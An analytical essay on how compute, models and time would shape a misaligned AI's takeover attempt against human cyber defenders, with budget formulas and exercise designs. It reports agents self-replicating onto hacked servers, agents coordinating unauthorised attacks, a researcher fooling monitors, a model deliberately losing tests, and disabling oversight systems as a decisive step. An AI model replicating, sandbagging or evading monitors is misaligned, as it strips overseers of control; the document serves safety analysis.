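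Flaws may also appear faster than defenders can remove them, as happens when companies keep changing their systems. Murphy and Stone add that some attacks need several flaws at once, so the number of flaws is only a rough measure of danger. Their larger objection is that the model is of little use to a firm that doesn't spend more in response to rising attacks.

Garfinkel and Dafoe relax the first assumption and find that defenders benefit if both sides tend to discover the same flaws. In the extreme case where both sides discover flaws in exactly the same order, an attacker with a hundredth of the defenders' effort never finds a flaw that the defenders haven't already found. Two agents running the same AI model probably come closer to this than two teams of human experts would. Defenders might therefore benefit from searching with the models that attackers are likely to use.

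An attacker with a better model could find flaws that the defenders can't find at any budget. antirez describes a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that a program could find only by combining three facts: a missing check on one number, an arithmetic overflow, and code that wrongly assumes some data will always exist. In his tests, weak models sometimes reported one of these as a problem but never connected them. More tokens from a weak model would add to d in the formula without protecting the system from this flaw.

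### Which defences are shared

The 1,000-target example suggests that the share of defensive spending that protects everyone matters more than the total. Much defensive work already protects many targets at once. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and had it fixed before the affected version was released. Security improvements by Apple and Google also protect some of the people who use Apple's devices and the companies that run their services on Google's computers.

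*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do. Attackers can choose whom to strike, but there are more defenders than attackers, and large technology firms monitor their clients, repair flaws and share information. A small organisation that can't afford its own specialists can therefore benefit from its suppliers' security teams.

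Defenders can also share access to stronger models before attackers have them. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) suggest that the companies with the most compute could use their stronger models to find flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to makers of critical software before releasing a model of that class more widely.

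Defenders have to do other work separately for each target. A supplier can fix a program once for everybody, but it usually can't choose a customer's passwords, decide which employees should have access to which files, or train those employees to recognise a fraudulent email. Murphy and Stone note that even firms using Google's infrastructure often have enough home-made software to need their own security work. The defender on the corporate network described earlier had left factory passwords in place, and a better operating system wouldn't have helped.

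Published fixes are partly shared and partly local, because somebody develops each fix once but every owner has to install it. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) expect AI to favour defence eventually, especially for phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update, but warn that a few years of constant hacking may come first. They are less optimistic about cars, fridges, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems.

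Slow installation can cancel most of the benefit. As a rough illustration, if the fix funded by the shared 10A in the 1,000-target example reaches only 320 targets, matching the share of UK businesses with a policy of installing updates within two weeks, an attacker who can't tell which targets have the fix breaks in 65% of the time instead of 9%. One who can tell succeeds 92% of the time. That is slightly more than if the defenders had shared nothing, because the shared money came out of local protection. Raising installation to 99% would protect nearly everyone but still leave ten targets for an attacker willing to hit any of them. An attacker who needs a particular target would probably find the fix already installed there.

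### Security as "proof of work"

Breunig also discusses spending on shared software when he compares security to cryptocurrency's "proof of work". He argues that if his rule that defenders must outspend attackers is right, open-source software becomes more valuable, because all the companies that depend on a program can pay to search it. In the 1,000-target example, each firm has 0.1A to spend. If each put a tenth of that into searching a program they all use, they would together spend 10A, which is 100 times any one firm's budget.

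Breunig acknowledges that although sharing software pools the defenders' money, attackers also gain more from breaking into a program that many firms use. An attacker might be willing to spend 10A on a flaw that gives access to all 1,000 targets. By the lottery formula, the attacker would then have about a 50% chance of success, and a success would be a disaster for every firm using the program.

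His evidence, AISI's tests on The Last Ones, is strongest on the attacker's side. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that by July 2026 four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Nobody defends that network or repairs it between attempts, so the results show that attackers benefit from spending more, but not how much defenders would have to spend to stop them.

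Spending slightly more than the attacker could be far too little or far more than necessary. Under the lottery formula, a defender who barely outspends an attacker still loses almost half the time, and needs to spend nine times as much as the attacker to cut its chance of losing to 10%. If both sides find the same flaws in the same order, a defender who spends slightly more will find everything the attacker can. If the attacker has a model that understands the OpenBSD flaw and the defender doesn't, no amount of spending is enough.

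Breunig's rule works best for one piece of software that both sides search with similar models. For a whole economy, it also matters where defenders outspend the attacker. In the 1,000-target example, defenders outspend the attacker 100 to one in total but still lose 91% of the time if every firm works alone.

### How an exercise could test this

An exercise could let an attacker choose among several networks and make the defender divide its budget before it knows which ones the attacker will choose. The defender could use its budget for local protection, such as checking one network's passwords and settings, or for shared protection, such as repairing a program that runs on every network. The attacker would then decide how many networks to attack and how much of its own budget to use on each.

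Scaling the 1,000-target example down to a laboratory exercise would make shared defence look much weaker than it is in the full example, because shared defence is less useful with fewer targets. With 20 targets and a total defence budget of 2A, an even split would still give each target 0.1A of protection. But putting a tenth of that budget into shared defence would give every target only 0.2A of shared protection, and the attacker's chance of success would fall from 91% to 78%, rather than to 9% as in the full example.

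A designer can correct for this by setting the defender's local and shared budgets separately. In one condition, the defender would have 0.1A for each of 20 networks and nothing for shared work. In the other, it would have 0.09A for each network and 10A for shared work. If the attacker had 25 million tokens, the first condition would cost about $64 per match and the second about $272, at the July 2026 price for Claude Opus 4.6. Ten matches of each would cost about $3,400 and would probably be enough to tell a 91% success rate from a 9% one. They would also test the example's assumption that a token of shared work protects each network as well as a token of local work.

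The designer would also have to decide whether the defender can move its resources during an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model assumes that reinforcements don't arrive in time, but a defender can start extra AI agents almost anywhere within minutes. If the defenders in the 1,000-target example keep half their budget in reserve and send it all to a target under attack, the attacker's chance of success there is 2%. If they notice only 80% of attacks in time, its average chance rises to 21%. A reserve would let defenders concentrate their resources, as attackers do, but separate organisations would have to agree to share it, and an attacker could try to draw it away with a false alarm.

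No published AI exercise appears to combine several targets, an attacker who chooses among them and a defender who must first divide a fixed budget between them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues came closest, with a network of 30 machines. Their attacker could choose which machines to attack, but the researchers chose which to defend, and neither side had a fixed token budget. They also compared local with shared defence, but the single shared defender made every server unreachable. So a fair comparison would have to require both kinds of defence to keep the services running.

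The Purdue experiment has most of the necessary rules. Researchers could replace its students with AI agents and its tokens with inference compute, and decide who wins each target through real break-in attempts. They would also need to add a shared defence option, which the students didn't have.

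## What compute, models and time each side would have in a takeover attempt

The 1,000-target example gave the defenders 100 times the attacker's compute, a ratio chosen only for convenience. Nobody knows what the ratio would be in a real takeover attempt. It would depend heavily on whether the misaligned AI was running on rented or stolen computers, on its developer's own computers, or on all the machines where customers use it. Published work gives rough estimates of how much compute it could have in each case, how good its model would be compared with the best one defenders could trust, and how long it could work before anyone noticed.

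The defenders start with most of the world's AI chips. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) estimates that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, over four years. The estimate is based on about $472 billion of revenue and reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 a chip. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 12 to 19 million chips. Some of the revenue came from networking equipment, but the estimate leaves out chips from other makers, such as Google, so 15 million is a reasonable round number for the total.

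### Copies on rented or stolen computers

In 2024 the evaluation group METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources for themselves and evade shutdown. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a server and install a working AI model there. The servers were easy targets, each with one flaw and no defences. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single A100 GPU, copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, but it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights, the parameters a copy needs to run. In a longer demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

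An A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, so running 1,000 copies on one A100 each would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. The world has about 15,000 times that many GPUs. The largest Qwen model in the tests needs two H100s, a newer chip, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. Running 10,000 copies of it would take 20,000 GPUs and cost $1.2 million to $1.9 million a day, and the defenders would still have about 750 times as many GPUs.

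It is unclear how an AI would earn that much. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calculates that ten V100s, old chips that together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more than enough compute for every misuse campaign it studied, including voice-clone scams and fake social media accounts. An AI could run scams with very little compute, but the calculation doesn't show how much money the scams would bring in.

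An AI that copied itself onto hacked servers wouldn't have to pay for compute. Each copy in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made another each hour, there would be almost 17 million after a day, more than the world's supply of GPUs. Suitable servers would run out long before then. The researchers think the main obstacle would be finding servers that have GPUs, are reachable from the internet and are weak enough to break into. Their agents didn't have to search because they were given each target's address, and the targets stored login details where real servers rarely keep them.

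Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, give a simple formula for whether such a population would keep growing:

change in population per round = N × (κ × p − μ)

Here N is the number of AIs running, p is the chance that an attempt to add more succeeds, κ is the number added per existing AI when an attempt succeeds, and μ is the share of AIs lost each round, for example because defenders shut them down. N grows if p is greater than μ ÷ κ.

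Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If half the copies disappeared every ten days, about 0.29% would disappear each hour. If each remaining copy made one attempt an hour and gained one new copy from each success, only about one in 350 attempts would need to succeed to keep the population steady. The larger Qwen model succeeded far more often in a chain of test machines, with a success rate of 9% on the second machine and 6% on the third.

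This probably makes replication look too easy. Real servers are harder to break into, and the owner of an expensive GPU may notice within hours that someone else is using it. Defenders who find one copy also learn what to look for in the others.

Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that collaboration can create a threshold in group size. If the AIs share what they learn, p rises with N, so a group of 100 might die out while a group of 10,000 running the same model keeps growing. They call this a toy theory and don't claim that it predicts real numbers. If it is roughly right, a delay in detecting the AIs could let them pass the threshold.

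### A model using its developer's own computers

A model that misused its developer's computers wouldn't need to steal its own weights or search for chips. Holden Karnofsky made a well-known estimate of how many copies a developer could run in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that it would take 10³⁰ operations to train the first AI able to do more or less all human intellectual work, and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy. The training compute would then be enough for

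10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

of running time, or roughly 300 million copies for a year.

These assumptions described an AI arriving in about 2036. Running that many copies would take about 3 × 10²² operations a second, three times the maximum output of all the world's AI hardware in 2023, according to an estimate that *GATE* (2025) cites. Karnofsky's number also depends on each copy needing little compute. If each needed 100 times as much to do the same work, because it had to reason at length, there would be only about 3 million copies.

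Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a newer estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that, with the clusters projected for about 2027, the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would do as much work as 300 million at human speed, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

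Both estimates cover all the compute used for training, and a misaligned AI could hardly take all of that unnoticed. Suppose a developer has a million GPUs and the AI secretly uses 1% of them. The AI would have 10,000 GPUs, the developer would have 99 times as many, and the world would have about 1,500 times as many. A large group of agents might not look unusual, since Crawley and Tanaka report that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 at once on a single mathematical problem.

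The best evidence on whether an AI could hide such activity comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected harder-to-stop deployments to become much more plausible within months, and much stronger models have appeared since.

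A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. The models that METR studied had to reason in readable text to do hard tasks, so hiding their plans would have been much harder for them than it was for the researcher.

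METR doesn't estimate how many days a hidden group could last. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a model spends several weeks making legitimate-looking requests for more compute and copying its weights to outside servers. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several outside copies are already running. The scenario shows how an AI could move from its developer's computers to stolen ones before anyone acted.

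### Many deployed copies acting together

Karnofsky thought humans would probably do most of the work of making AIs numerous, because running them is profitable. If the AIs shared a hidden goal, they could behave well until they saw a chance to act together.

Suppose one model runs on a tenth of the world's 15 million GPUs. If every copy joined the attack and kept control of its hardware, the attacker would have 1.5 million GPUs and everyone else would have only nine times as many. If the copies kept doing their normal work and diverted 1% of their compute, they would have the equivalent of 15,000 GPUs, which is somewhat less compute than the 10,000 copies running on rented H100s would have.

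If only one developer's model turned against humans, the AIs of competing companies and governments could help to stop it, so a common objection to takeover scenarios is that no single AI could overpower everyone. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power doesn't help if the AIs coordinate against humans, because the relevant comparison is then between the total resources of AIs and those of humans. Such coordination would require AIs with different developers and different training to join the same side.

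Agents have already coordinated without permission on a smaller scale. Crawley and Tanaka describe an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To obtain rewards, OpenAI's agents set up a message board on its internal systems, used it to share flaws they had found, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. As of its spring 2026 report, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

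The owner of a machine running a deployed copy of an AI usually knows it is there and can switch it off. The owner can then run a different model on the same chips, which moves compute from the attacker to the defenders. Karnofsky accepts that humans could shut down the main data centres once the threat was obvious, so he argues that the AIs would first need a safe base, such as servers rented by human allies. While they prepared, most copies would have to avoid suspicious behaviour, so defenders might get little warning.

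| Where the AI runs | Attacker's compute in the examples | Defenders' total ÷ attacker's | Attacker's model compared with the best trusted model | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented or stolen computers | 1,000 to 20,000 GPUs | 750 to 15,000 | Months behind if open-weight, possibly ahead if the AI has stolen its own weights | Perhaps days: a median of ten for ordinary intruders |
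| Its developer's computers | 10,000 GPUs | About 1,500 | Probably ahead | Unknown; weeks in one imagined scenario |
| Customers' deployed copies | 15,000 to 1.5 million GPUs | 9 to about 1,000 | Level or ahead | Possibly none before the copies act |

### Which model the defenders can trust

The world's best model may be the attacker in a takeover attempt, so it is hard to say what equally good models for both sides would mean. If the best model is the attacker, defenders would have to choose between other copies of it, an older model they trust more, and a model from a rival developer.

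Defenders who fall back on an older model can lose a lot of capability. AISI found that, with 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If defenders had stopped trusting Mythos Preview in April 2026 and switched to Opus 4.6, they would have had a weaker model even with the same token budget. The difference may be greater on harder tasks, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run. Both tests measured attack, so they don't show how much worse the older models would be at defence.

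Another copy of the suspect model would be as capable as the attacker, but it might share the attacker's goals or overlook the same weaknesses. Defenders could still use it for work they can check, such as a software fix that a trusted model and a human expert both review. Letting it decide which security alarms to ignore would be much riskier.

An exercise in which Opus 4.6 both attacks and defends gives the two sides equal models only if the defending copy is loyal. A more realistic exercise might give the defender a weaker model, or the same model with some chance that it secretly helps the attacker.

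### How long a better model stays ahead

If an AI outside its developer's control runs on an open-weight model, defenders will probably have better models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. On AISI's simulated networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. The gap was therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. AISI calls this gap "preparation time", when defenders can use abilities that attackers can't yet get from a model without safeguards.

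The gap may be slightly smaller than these figures suggest, because the testers didn't try to get the best possible results from the open models. AISI also warns that the figures don't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Some early evidence comes from The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish. Kimi K3, whose developer planned to release its weights at the end of July, has also finished it, though it succeeded less often. The gap on this one measure was therefore about four months.

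Developers can also give defenders a head start by restricting who may use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). The selected defenders therefore had Mythos Preview for about nine weeks before that release, and for longer before attackers could expect a similar model without safeguards.

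How much defenders could do with that time is uncertain. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), judged Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear. Defenders most need to discover flaws so that they can fix them early. Nine weeks also isn't long enough for every organisation to install the fixes. A head start helps against people or AIs that get a similar model later, but not against the restricted model itself.

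Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest compute holders tend to get new capabilities first, because better chips and algorithms let the biggest spenders train better models than before. They call this the performance effect. The same improvements also make it cheaper to train a model to a given standard, so more people can do it, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

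Suppose a dangerous ability takes $1 billion of training compute today and the cost halves every year. A developer that spends $500 million per model will reach it in one year, while one that spends $50 million will need more than four. By then the larger developer will have moved well ahead. In practice the largest developers keep increasing their spending and discover improvements that they don't share. Their lead shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling, and others can catch up at once if a developer publishes its weights or someone steals them.

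This is partly reassuring, since it gives defenders with the best models time to fix flaws first. But Pilz and colleagues say that dangerous abilities such as evading human control will probably appear first in the largest developers' models. The first AI able to attempt a takeover would therefore probably start on its developer's computers, when nobody had a better model to use against it. By the time open-weight models could attempt a takeover, defenders would have had stronger models for months, though these would help only if they were trustworthy.

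### Whether more compute can replace a better model

Defenders who have to use a weaker model could try to make up for it with more inference compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to perform equally well. The work came from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, but doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views.

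The example behind the estimate gives a smaller factor, about 14. One group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. An earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Ruiloba Portilla cites, ranged from 10 to 100.

A weaker model may also use less compute per token, because models trained with less compute are often smaller. If the weaker model were a third of the size, producing 14 times as many tokens would take less than five times the compute. Using a weaker model could therefore increase the compute needed by much less than a factor of 25, at least on questions like these.

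If the factor of 25 held for every tenfold gap in training compute, defenders with 750 times the attacker's compute could make up for using a model trained with a hundredth as much compute as the attacker's, since 25 × 25 is 625. But Ruiloba Portilla finds that extra tokens stop helping past a certain point, and that models trained with more compute do better at every token budget. The benefit of extra tokens also varies between tasks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller one gained more on another test. Larger models generally had a greater advantage on harder tests, and a takeover attempt would probably involve many long and difficult tasks.

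The cyber tests also suggest limits to what more tokens can do. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, then stalled with plenty of tokens left. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If it lacked the skill, more tokens probably wouldn't help.

Extra tokens take time as well. If a defender's model needs 25 times as many tokens as the attacker's model used in a five-hour attack, and both work at the same speed, the defender will take about five days to respond. Running many copies in parallel can shorten this, but only if the copies can divide the work.

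### What the defenders could use in time

The world's 15 million GPUs belong to many companies in different countries, and most are busy with other work. During an attack, defenders could use only the chips that owners were willing to redirect and that could run a trusted model soon enough. If owners redirected 1% in time, the defenders would have 150,000 GPUs. That is 7.5 times as many as an AI with 20,000, whereas all 15 million would be 750 times as many. If the AI reached its goal before anyone noticed, redirecting chips would make no difference.

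The same problem could arise inside an AI company. In the earlier example, the developer had a million GPUs and the AI secretly used 10,000 of them. If the developer used 1% of its GPUs for monitoring, the two sides would begin with equal compute. The developer could quickly gain the advantage by stopping its agents, but it would first have to realise that something was wrong and be willing to interrupt its work.

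Defenders may also lose time working out what is attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape the international response. Defenders who don't know which model is attacking also can't tell which models to stop using.

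There is little research on how quickly governments and companies could respond. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have worked extensively on aligning AI and preventing a loss of control, but very little on what to do after an AI begins operating outside human control. Estimates of how much compute defenders could redirect within an hour or a day are therefore largely guesses.

An attacking AI might not be able to use all its compute. Its copies on thousands of hacked machines may have slow connections, and defenders can find some of them before the attack begins. But the attacker chooses when to start, so it can wait until enough copies are ready. The defenders have to begin with whatever they already have running and any fixes they have installed.

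## What each budget choice lets one conclude about takeover

Nobody can stage a takeover attempt as an experiment, and estimates of the compute, time and model access each side would have are too rough to reproduce in a smaller exercise. Smaller exercises still provide some evidence about takeover, but the conclusions they support depend on how the designer set the budgets.

| Budget design | What a result can support | An inference that doesn't follow |
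|---|---|---|
| Equal for both sides | One role is harder than the other on this task, with this model and budget | Defenders won most matches, so human institutions would beat a misaligned AI |
| Copied from a real threat | A forecast for that attacker and that defender | The bank stopped a simulated gang, so it would stop an AI trying to take over |
| More for the attacker than it could really get | A claim of safety, if the attacker still fails | The attacker won, so a real one would win too |
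| Many budgets for each side | How the result changes across the budgets tested | The trend continues at budgets far above them |
| Nothing for a live defender | What the attacker can do when nobody responds | It would succeed as often on a network that someone is watching |

The best of these designs for arguing that a system is safe is to give the attacker more resources than it could really get, because the designer then needs only an upper limit on those resources. Suppose a developer believes a misaligned model could secretly use at most 10,000 GPUs. Renting 10,000 A100s for a day costs $240,000 to $480,000 at the prices given earlier, which a large developer could afford for an important test. If the attacker fails with that much compute, it would probably fail with less.

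"Probably" is needed because extra resources sometimes hurt, as they did when a small model ran 66 defending agents and locked itself out of its own machine. The budget also has to be generous in time, access and knowledge of the target, since an attacker with 10,000 GPUs and one hour might fail where one with 100 GPUs and a month would succeed. The attacking model has to be at least as good as the one the developer is worried about. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, but those failures were no evidence that the network could keep out GPT-6.2 Astra.

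A misaligned model that plays the attacker may also lose on purpose, since a poor result could persuade its developer to relax security. Testers can reduce this risk by using several models from different developers, or human experts with AI tools.

Even an honest attacker has to fail many times before the result is reassuring. If it fails in ten out of ten runs, the 95% confidence upper limit on its true success rate is still 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

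If an exercise gives the attacker less than it would really have and the attacker still wins, the result supports a warning. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and an AI attempting a takeover could surely spend more, so this supports a warning about unmonitored networks.

### From one breach to a takeover

An AI that breaks into a company's network controls some computers until somebody notices. Lasting control over human institutions would take much more. Suppose it required eight successes: getting past the developer's monitoring, copying the model's weights to outside computers, keeping the copies running, getting money, breaking into important systems, staying hidden in them, defeating attempts to shut the copies down, and holding on to power afterwards. The list is only an illustration, and a real attempt might need fewer stages or many more. If the stages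 are independent,

chance of takeover = chance at stage 1 × chance at stage 2 × … × chance at stage 8

If the AI had a 91% chance of success at every stage, the figure from the 1,000-target example, it would take over about 47% of the time. At 75% per stage, it would take over 10% of the time, and at 50%, about 0.4% of the time. So an AI could win half its matches as the attacker in an exercise and still have a very small chance of takeover.

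The overall chance of takeover could also be larger than the measured success rates suggest, because multiplying the rates for each stage compounds the errors in them. An exercise of 30 matches that finds a 50% success rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Over eight stages, the overall chance would be 0.01% if the true rate were 32% at every stage and 4.6% if it were 68%, which is more than 400 times as high.

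A long chain of steps gives little protection against an attacker that rarely fails at any one of them. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, that result would imply a 96.3% chance of completing each one. The newer version finished in six of ten attempts, which would imply 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate. Neither version faced a live defender, though.

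The budget also has to last for the whole campaign. The 91% figure assumes that the attacker uses its whole budget, A, against a target with 0.1A of protection. If the budget is money and the attacker divides it equally among eight such stages, it has 0.125A for each. By the same formula, its chance of success at each stage falls to 56%, and its chance of completing all eight falls from 47% to 0.9%. Hardware doesn't have to be divided this way, because an AI can reuse the same GPUs at each stage. A designer studying long campaigns should therefore state whether the attacker's budget is a fixed amount to spend or a number of machines that it keeps.

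### When the stages aren't independent

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage can make takeover look far less likely than it is, because the same abilities help at many stages. Suppose researchers think an AI is equally likely to be extremely capable, with a 99% chance of passing each stage, or fairly weak, with a 1% chance. The average chance of passing each stage is then 50%, and multiplying that across eight stages gives 0.4%. The AI's actual chance of passing all eight is about 46%, because an AI capable enough to pass one stage will nearly always pass the rest.

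Defenders can share weaknesses too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that when many applications rely on one AI model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the same model monitors the developer's computers, guards the banks and checks requests to rent servers, an AI that learns to fool it has passed several stages at once.

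Retries also raise the odds of success. An AI with a 50% chance of passing a stage on each try, and up to three tries per stage, passes each stage 87.5% of the time and all eight 34% of the time. Separate attempts by different AIs also raise the odds that at least one succeeds. If each of 100 AIs has a 0.39% chance of passing all eight stages, that probability is about 32%.

These last figures assume that defenders learn nothing from failed attempts. In practice, defenders who noticed one would probably fix the weakness it used, watch similar models more closely and perhaps stop running them. Unnoticed failures are more dangerous, because the AI can learn from them while the defenders don't.

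An exercise can measure some of these connections by making the attacker complete several stages in a row against the same defenders. Testing each stage separately, with a fresh attacker and defender, would miss the skills the attacker carries over from earlier stages and the warnings those stages give the defenders.

### How discovery changes the budget ratio

Defenders who discover a campaign can move their resources to the place under attack. Suppose they have 100A in total and have put 0.1A at each stage, as in the 1,000-target example. If they then discover the attacker and send 10A to the next stage, the budget ratio there rises from 0.1 to about 10, and the attacker's chance of passing that stage falls from 91% to 9%. Its chance of passing two more stages is less than 1%.

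The outcome therefore depends heavily on how soon the defenders notice. When the attacker can reuse its hardware at every stage, a 5% chance of discovery after each of the first seven stages lowers the attacker's overall chance of success from 47% to 33%. A 20% chance of discovery lowers it to about 10%, and a 50% chance to about 0.4%. The two sides' total budgets do not change across these cases. A single budget ratio can therefore describe a short break-in reasonably well, but not a campaign that lasts for weeks.

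Slowing the attacker down gives defenders more time to notice it. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers because defenders can impose delays. But this advantage depends on AI doing defensive work reliably and on defenders keeping up with new flaws and methods of attack, and CSET calls it "far from guaranteed".

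Discovering an attacker isn't always enough, either. The Opus defender on the corporate network noticed the attacker and still lost. In a takeover attempt, defenders might also lack permission to use the capabilities they have. A hostile AI can ignore the law, but *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that the people and companies in charge of a defensive AI have to obey it, so the defensive AI might not be allowed to break into other people's servers to stop a hostile AI there.

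Discovery can also change the attacker's behaviour. An AI that has tried to stay hidden may act faster and more openly once it knows its developer has found it. If it has already copied itself elsewhere, extra safeguards on the developer's computers will do little to stop it.

To study this, designers could let the defender move its budget during the exercise, record when it first recognises the attack, and report the ratio of the two sides' budgets at the point of attack before and after that moment. The exercise would also need some false alarms, because otherwise a defender could do well by moving its whole budget to the first suspicious event, which in a real organisation would usually be harmless.

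### One decisive target

The eight-stage calculation may leave out the most dangerous possibility, which is that breaking into one target makes the other stages easy. The systems that oversee the AI are a good candidate for such a target. If the defenders have a 50% chance of discovering the campaign after each stage, the attacker succeeds about 0.4% of the time. If the attacker first disables the oversight systems, its success rate rises to 47%. An AI with an even chance of disabling them would therefore take over nearly a quarter of the time, even though every later stage is as well protected as before.

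Monitoring systems can be weak points. The defender's own monitoring system was a weak point on the corporate network, and so were Anthropic's monitors when METR's researcher tested them.

A developer's model weights are another possible decisive target, because nobody can reliably take back a stolen copy. An AI that got its weights out could keep running after its developer shut down the original, so the theft would permanently remove one of the defenders' easiest responses. It wouldn't amount to a takeover, because the AI would still need computers, money and some way of gaining power.

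If only a few targets are decisive, defenders can concentrate their resources there too. How much they need depends on how reliably the side with more resources at a target wins. Under the lottery formula, cutting the attacker's chance of winning one target to 1% takes 99 times the attacker's budget, which is almost everything the defenders have in the 1,000-target example. With an exponent of 2 in the more general formula, it takes about ten times the attacker's budget, so the defenders would be able to protect several such targets.

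An exercise with a single target gives better evidence about that target than about a whole takeover. A developer could build a copy of its monitoring system, or of the servers that hold its model weights, and give an attacker more time, compute and inside knowledge than a misaligned model could have. If the attacker kept failing, that would be good evidence that a misaligned model would also fail by that particular route.

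### Whether the defenders' resources make takeover infeasible

Some writers argue that takeover would be much harder than popular scenarios suggest because of the resources human institutions start with. Their critics mostly doubt that humans could still use enough of those resources when they needed them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. They want researchers to measure the balance between attack and defence in each field, not just what attackers can do. They also argue that many protections against human attackers would work against a misaligned AI. A fraudulent email, for example, has to get past a spam filter, the browser's warnings, the computer's access controls and an employee who may have had security training. Banks and other institutions have similar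 layers of checks on important decisions, and an AI would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it much authority.

Their argument assumes that defenders have AI roughly comparable to the attacker's and that people keep control of the institutions where the checks operate. They reject the idea that a system would become so intelligent that it could easily defeat every attempt to detect deception. They acknowledge that, if they are wrong, some measures they favour, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

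In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from software testing. For years, automated tools have been much better than unaided people at finding some kinds of flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools and deeper access to their own systems. The essay deals mainly with people misusing AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan are less confident about how quickly defenders will adapt. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt new technology, while schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies lack good defences now. They say governments need to spend heavily on these places and have so far done too little.

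The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that ordinary cybersecurity depends on attackers being limited. Most organisations can assume that no enemy will devote a government's resources to breaking into them, that hackers won't overthrow the legal system, and that their own tools, such as spam filters, aren't secretly working for the attackers. A hostile superintelligence would break all of these assumptions, so the paper compares the problem to espionage, where an agency worries about whether its own staff are loyal. It agrees that monitoring and other controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, and mainly disagrees about how long AI will stay at that level.

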